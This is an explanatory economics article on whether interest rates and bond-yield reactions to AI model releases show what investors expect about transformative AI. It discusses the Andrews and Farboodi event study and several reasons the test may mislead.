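A 50% chance of AGI in 2035 raises the interest rate by much less than half as much as certainty does. A fixed payment in 2056 is worth most to people if AGI hasn't made them rich, so the bond's price depends mainly on its value in that case. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of fast growth by the 2030s, but not that they put the chance below 10%. A 10% chance would raise the rate by only 0.3 points, which ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing could easily hide.

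### How bonds reacted to new models

A more sensitive test is to measure how interest rates change when news about AI comes out. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied US government bond yields around major model releases by five AI developers in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds moved similarly.

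In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average AI release either lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or made them expect slower growth. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower interest rates, but their calculations suggest it didn't cause this drop.

The first explanation is hard to believe if taken literally. Fifteen releases at 0.13 points each would have lowered the yearly probability by about two points in two years. Unless other news raised it between releases, investors must have started 2023 with a yearly probability of at least 2%, or about 45% over thirty years.

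A simpler possibility is that the timing was a coincidence. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so if yields fell during those weeks for another reason, that fall would have been counted several times. Andrews and Farboodi allow for other news in their statistical tests, but the results for long-term bonds are significant only if release dates are effectively random.

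### Why the test may fail

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. In the equation, growth means more of the same consumption, and extra consumption matters less as people get richer. If AI instead let people buy thirty more years of healthy life, they might save more now to pay for them, and rates could fall.

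Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save, even if they expect the economy to boom. Fear of extinction may not make people borrow and spend, because someone who thinks disaster is likely still needs savings in case it doesn't come.

Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect to control more AI labour if they are wealthier when AI arrives. Well before the technology exists, they become so reluctant to lend that one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A rise that large would be obvious, but it would happen only if ordinary households believed in transformative AI and planned for it.

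The test also assumes that better-informed investors can correct the price. An investor who was sure AGI would come in 2035 could bet on higher interest rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back after their price fell. But if other investors did not agree with her until 2034, she would have to pay the interest on those bonds for eight years and might run out of money before the price fell.
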